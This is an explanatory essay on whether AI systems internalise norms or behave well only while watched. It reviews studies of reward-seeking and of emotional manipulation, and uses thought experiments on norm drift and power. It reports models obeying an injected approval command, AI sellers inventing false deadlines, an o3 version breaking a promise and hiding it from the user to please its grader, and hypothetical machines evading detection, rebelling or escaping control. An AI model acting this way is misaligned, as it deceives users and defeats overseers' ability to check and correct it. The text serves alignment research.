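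Cassel and colleagues tested how much wording alone could move a language model. They told Claude Opus 4.8 that it had about 12 minutes left, roughly what it needed to finish its own task. It then saw a message from another AI agent working on a difficult proof, and could either reply or carry on working:

| What the other agent wrote | Claude replied |
|---|---|
| It was making steady progress | 2 of 150 times |
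| It was going slowly but could see a way forward | 0 of 150 |
| The proof was not clicking, so it was regrouping | 1 of 150 |
| It had been stuck for hours and was frustrated | 142 of 150 |
| It was exhausted, demoralised and felt it was failing | 150 of 150 |

A separate AI model gave the third and fourth messages the same distress score, yet Claude's response changed almost completely between them. Claude may have responded to the need for help as well as to the emotion, since an agent stuck for hours is less likely to manage alone. But anyone can falsely claim to have been stuck for hours.

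Emotional stories sway language models much less when the models have to apply a rule. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models decisions such as whether to refinance the mortgage of someone whose credit score was 672 when the minimum was 680. Some versions included a vivid story of hardship, and others a dull passage of the same length. The stories had almost no effect, with a Cohen's h (a measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.003. If half of applicants would otherwise succeed, that is about 0.15 percentage points. Earlier studies of people found effects of 0.3 to 0.8, or about 15 to 36 points from the same baseline.

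The result held even when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore such stories. *Judge AI* (2026) similarly found that GPT, acting as a judge, treated sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike, even after researchers told it to take sympathy into account.

Designers could protect a machine's most important decisions with rules, but they would lose some of the benefit of sympathy, which is most useful where no rule fits. Rules can also be gamed. When Chun and Elkins inserted a direct command to approve the application regardless, seven of the eight models obeyed.

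People and other machines would have good reason to look for weak points in a machine without such rules. In *EvoEmo* (2025), AI sellers that researchers had optimised for profit learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about demand. With a sympathetic buyer, sellers might just as easily learn to fake distress.

*EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated debt negotiations with debtors who used tactics such as threats and playing the victim. Larger models generally coped better than small ones. The paper also introduced a system that tracked a debtor's emotions over several turns and could change its approach if at least four of the last five were negative, though a debtor in real financial trouble might show the same pattern. The system often helped small models reach agreements, but the tests measured repayment and agreement, so they cannot show whether it could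 tell real distress from an act.

A machine could check people's stories and remember who had deceived it before. But every reason to suspect that someone is faking distress also makes it easier to believe that he is fine, even if he isn't. For example, a nurse who has met several patients who exaggerated their pain may find it easier to tell herself that her current patient is exaggerating too.

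## Telling held norms from watched behaviour, and whether they would hold in a learner stronger than its teachers

A machine that people can fool by faking distress could itself deceive its makers, by behaving well only while they watch. To tell whether it had internalised a norm, they would need to know what it does when it thinks nobody will find out, which is the same problem psychologists have when they study children.

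### Leaving a child alone

Psychologists usually give a child a reason to break a rule, leave the room and film her with a hidden camera. In one test, her mother forbids her to touch some attractive toys and leaves her alone with them and a dull sorting job. In another, she can win a prize by hitting a target with sticky balls, but she has to throw with her back to it, so she can hardly win without cheating.

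A girl who leaves a forbidden toy alone with no adult in the room may have accepted the rule, but she may also not have wanted the toy much, or have feared that her mother would find out. She might also break the rule on another day. Nearly all the boys in Freedman's study left a forbidden toy robot alone at first, but those he had threatened severely usually chose it when they could play freely six weeks later.

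In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in class, at home and in games. Children who were honest in one situation were only slightly more likely to be honest in another, with correlations of around .2. Roger Burton's re-analysis (1963) found some general tendency towards honesty, but a single test measures it poorly.

Jared Piazza, Jesse Bering and Gordon Ingram (2011) had children aged five to nine play the ball game. Some played alone, some were told that an invisible woman called Princess Alice was sitting in the room, and some had a real adult in the room. Children who believed in Princess Alice cheated less, as did those with a real adult present. The believers may have differed from the sceptics in other ways, but some children apparently kept the rule because they thought somebody could see them.

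### Giving copies of a machine opposite beliefs

Researchers can copy a machine, give the copies opposite beliefs and compare their behaviour, which nobody can do with a child. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models to test whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave identically.

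The team taught the beliefs through fake news articles, memos and style guides. Each copy read about 9,200 of them, half about the grader's preference and half about the other party's. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code, A, and that users prefer another, B. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader's influence is then the difference between two rates:

influence = rate of A when the grader likes A and users like B − rate of A when the grader likes B and users like A

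A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, one that always follows users scores −100, and one that ignores both scores 0. The researchers mostly reported the difference in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

They did not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. They also had to describe the grader and the users as disagreeing. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leaders must favour it too.

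To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders. The test mostly identified whom each version was trying to please. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

The team then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew as training went on, while the balance between users, leaders and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

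Code style is morally neutral, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
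|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, belief about the grader also affected the late version much more than the early one.

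The late model might have passed an ordinary honesty test if it believed the grader wanted honesty. But the documents may have changed more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its training may have differed from o3's in some way that matters, so it is too early to say that reinforcement learning generally makes models follow their graders.

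Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence that a model would behave well elsewhere. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user.

The designers of a brain-like AGI could adapt this test, but they would have to choose carefully which of the machine's beliefs to vary. A machine that wants Hugh's approval ought to change its behaviour somewhat if it learns that his opinions have changed. The designers would learn more by keeping his opinions fixed and varying only whether the machine thinks he will find out what it did. If it lies to him only when it expects not to be caught, it has not internalised honesty. Because a brain-like AGI never stops learning, a machine that passes this test today might fail it next year.

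### Why varied lessons may not help

Teachers often vary a lesson to make sure that a pupil has learned the right thing. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, because the coin was usually there. Moving the coin around would have exposed the mistake. But varying the lessons cannot distinguish a pupil who does what the teacher wants from one who does what the grader rewards if the two agree in every lesson.

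More varied training may even favour learners that work out what the grader wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, and working out what the grader wants is one of them.

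Training on more kinds of task favours working out what the grader wants over learning a separate trick for each kind. If a model gets 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task, it can practise each trick 1,000 times. If the same attempts cover 1,000 kinds, it can practise each trick only ten times. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way.

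*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominate. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

A trait can also spread without being rewarded directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a trait's spread to how strongly it is associated with success. In a small simulation, a trait that the reward function ignored became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If a machine's most helpful answers also happened to be flattering, Hugh could make it more flattering while meaning to reward only helpfulness.

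Varied lessons still have some use. Sincerely trying to do what Hugh intends works in many environments, as seeking reward does, so variety should favour both over narrow tricks. The machine that seeks reward does better than the sincere one only when Hugh or the grader makes a mistake. The designers would therefore need accurate grading as well as variety, and accurate grading gets harder as the machine learns to do things its teachers cannot check.

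### When nobody can catch the machine

A norm that survives ordinary tests could still fail once a machine is much more capable than its teachers. Let breaking a norm gain the machine 1 point, getting caught cost it 10, and the mere thought of breaking the norm cost it 0.3. If p is the chance of getting caught, the machine's total from breaking the norm is:

1 − 10p − 0.3 = 0.7 − 10p

This is negative only if p is above 0.07, so the machine complies only while it has more than a 7% chance of getting caught. A person who deals with others about as clever as she is may often face a risk like that. A very capable machine might get the risk down to 0.1%, and then the norm would break unless one of the other numbers changed:

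| What changes | Original value | Value needed at a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting caught | 10 | More than 700 |
| Cost of the thought alone | 0.3 | More than 0.99 |
| Gain from breaking the norm | 1 | Less than 0.31 |

Harsher punishment is a poor solution, because the punishment has to grow as the risk of being caught shrinks. At a risk of one in a million, it would have to exceed 700,000 points. The thought of breaking the norm never needs to subtract much more than 1 point, however well the machine can hide. But a more powerful machine can also gain more by breaking the norm. If it gained 100 points, the thought would have to subtract nearly 100.

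In Byrnes's model, the thought of breaking a norm can feel bad because the thinker imagines how an admired person would react. Whether the norm would hold in a very powerful machine therefore depends largely on how strong that feeling is and how long it lasts.

### Can pride do the job?

Byrnes went back and forth on this question for a long time. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he has an imaginary pessimist and optimist debate it.

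The pessimist thinks that Approval Reward makes people behave well mainly because they have similar amounts of power and can shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught because it could happen. On this view, a vastly more intelligent machine could devise lies so safe that the idea of getting caught would make no sense to it, and nothing would then stop it from lying.

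The optimist answers that people also take pride in their virtues, and that some try to live up to an imagined audience that cannot catch them misbehaving. The pessimist doubts that this lasts without real people around to approve or object, since unchecked power tends to corrupt. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for about three decades. He adds that if humans do need occasional correction from others, that need may depend on an adjustable setting in the brain, which designers could set differently in a machine.

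One leader is weak evidence, and many people would dispute Byrnes's description of him. Better evidence comes from diplomats at the United Nations in New York, who until late 2002 could ignore parking tickets without legal penalty. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from Sweden, Canada and Japan left no tickets unpaid, while those from Kuwait left more than 200 each per year. Once the city could take away their parking privileges, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. Some diplomats evidently kept the rule without enforcement, though they may have worried about how their colleagues or governments would react. Many others kept it only once the city enforced it.

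Experiments on power are less reassuring. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom to choose, were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people for whom being moral was a small part of their self-image, but with less selfish behaviour in those for whom it was a large part. This is closer to what the optimist would hope for. If it is right, power may weaken a norm that rests on fear and strengthen one that rests on pride. But the participants had little power, and even a dictator needs other people to carry out his orders. A brain-like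 AGI might surpass everyone else in ability by more than any human ever has.

Fear of getting caught is also different from kindness. Byrnes's optimist points out that a ruthless machine that feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

One reader nevertheless suggested making machines averse to risk, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. A machine that strongly preferred a small, certain payment to a gamble would have little reason to attempt a takeover that might fail. Risk aversion would shrink the gain in the table, so the machine would not need much pride.

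Byrnes replied with an example in which people need the machine's advice to stop somebody else's dangerous AI. The machine has three options:

- It can rebel, with a 50% chance of success.
- It can recommend a plan that sounds good but will not work, which earns it a certain $500 before the dangerous AI destroys everyone.
- It can give honest advice, which people may reject, in which case it earns nothing and the dangerous AI wins.

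A machine cautious enough to prefer the certain $500 to a rebellion may also prefer it to the risk of being honest. Honest advice can be the machine's best choice only if people are more than 50% likely to follow it. The example applies only where people cannot check the advice in time, but those are the cases where they would most need the machine to be honest.

Byrnes concludes that some human motives survive extreme differences in power, but only in the right circumstances. He hopes to create those circumstances through the desire-first route, in which a machine comes to take pride in something it already enjoys.

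### The updating dilemma

The pessimist thinks there is a deep reason pride needs real people to sustain it. The designers must either keep updating the labels that teach the machine what counts as honest or stop at some point. Its emotion detectors raise the same dilemma, which Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma.

Suppose Hugh's reactions supply the labels for honesty. At first, the machine talks to him in ordinary conversation, and he is good at judging whether it is being honest. Later it invents a way to present evidence that misleads Hugh even though every statement is true. He calls this honest, so if the machine is still learning from his labels, it learns that honesty includes misleading him. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once somebody tries to score well on it.

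If the designers stop the updates before that happens, Hugh can no longer teach the machine the wrong lesson. But the machine's concepts keep changing as it learns about the world. Its dislike of lying may stay as strong as ever but still be tied to an old idea of lying as saying false sentences. If the machine by then influences people mostly by designing simulations for them to explore, the dislike won't apply to most of what it does.

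The numbers in the earlier example have the same problem. If the machine keeps learning and never gets caught, the 0.3 it loses by thinking about breaking the norm may fall to 0.1, and it will then comply only when the risk is above 9%. Stopping the learning would keep the figure at 0.3, but the idea it is attached to might become outdated.

Byrnes used to associate stopping some of these updates with making a machine less ruthless, but he now considers that a mistake. Stopping them can produce phobias and caution, but a machine becomes kind only if its reward responds to the right thing, such as its belief that other people are happy.

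He has often rejected a plan because of one side of the dilemma, then rejected its replacement because of the other. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that humanity would face even if AGI were impossible. He prefers continued updating partly because human societies already work that way. He would also have the machine advise people about new technologies before anyone builds them, so that it has to apply its values to fewer new situations at once. But he admits that merely thinking hard about philosophy could change the machine's concepts a great deal.

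Byrnes also expects the machine to use foresight to protect its values. This would help only if those values were already good, because a machine that had learned the wrong idea of honesty would protect that idea just as carefully.

### Norms that drift

A machine could also follow every norm while slowly changing the norms to suit its stronger drive, which is the pessimist's earlier worry about sympathy and drugging people. In an invented example, today's norms are at 0 on a scale where 100 is a world in which machines drug everybody into permanent bliss. People reject any change of more than 2 points at a time, but get used to each smaller change before the next one comes. A machine that moves them 1 point a year will reach 100 in a century without people rejecting any step. If it instead applies the 2-point limit to the total change from the original norms, it will stop after two years.

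Byrnes's optimist expects a proud machine to make the second comparison. The pessimist accuses him of contradicting himself. Pride was supposed to be safe because it concerns what the machine does now rather than a distant goal, but now the machine has to care about where society will be in a hundred years.

The optimist replies that people see their lives as stories with a past, a present and a future. A machine could want to be cooperative today and also want to be the sort of character who leads humanity somewhere good. The pessimist accepts that this sounds nice, but sees no reason to think concern for the future would win when it conflicted with what seemed admirable now. The optimist answers that he claimed only that the plan might work.

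Byrnes also asks why humans, who feel sympathy too, do not force one another into experience machines. The pessimist suspects that in the long run they might, as societies drift towards whatever is most rewarding. Byrnes thinks this drift could happen in practice but is not inevitable. The scale example supports his view, since the outcome depends on which comparison the machine makes. But it also shows that a machine could pass every yearly test on the way to 100 if each year's testers used the norms of their own time.

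### How human the motives need to be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even an AI with quite alien motives can be safe, as long as it follows instructions and does not try to seize power in the situations it actually encounters. In his view, it does not have to share human values so completely that people could hand the future over to it.

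On this view, designers could replace pride with any aversion to breaking norms that stays strong enough when the chance of getting caught is 0.1%. They might find a simpler one than Byrnes's mixture of admiration, imagined audiences and shared enthusiasms.

Byrnes would partly agree that the standard depends on the job. He prefers a machine that studies the dangers of advanced AI and discusses them with people to one that deals with them by itself. Small flaws in the first machine's values matter less because it mostly shares ideas. The second could build whatever future it wanted, and Byrnes expects it would escape human control permanently.

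Even the adviser needs to care about the future to the right degree, which he finds hard to specify. If it cares too much, it may escape and act on its own, and if it cares too little, it will not concentrate on what is important. He thinks a middle ground exists because some people seem to have found it. This is an advantage of starting from human motives, since designers would have no such examples to learn from with an alien motive.

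Carlsmith's argument lowers the standard that designers have to meet, but checking whether they have met it remains almost as hard. An AI may encounter a situation in which it could take control and nobody could stop it. Its makers can stage an imitation of that situation, which the AI may recognise as a test, but they cannot safely expose it to the real one to see what it does.
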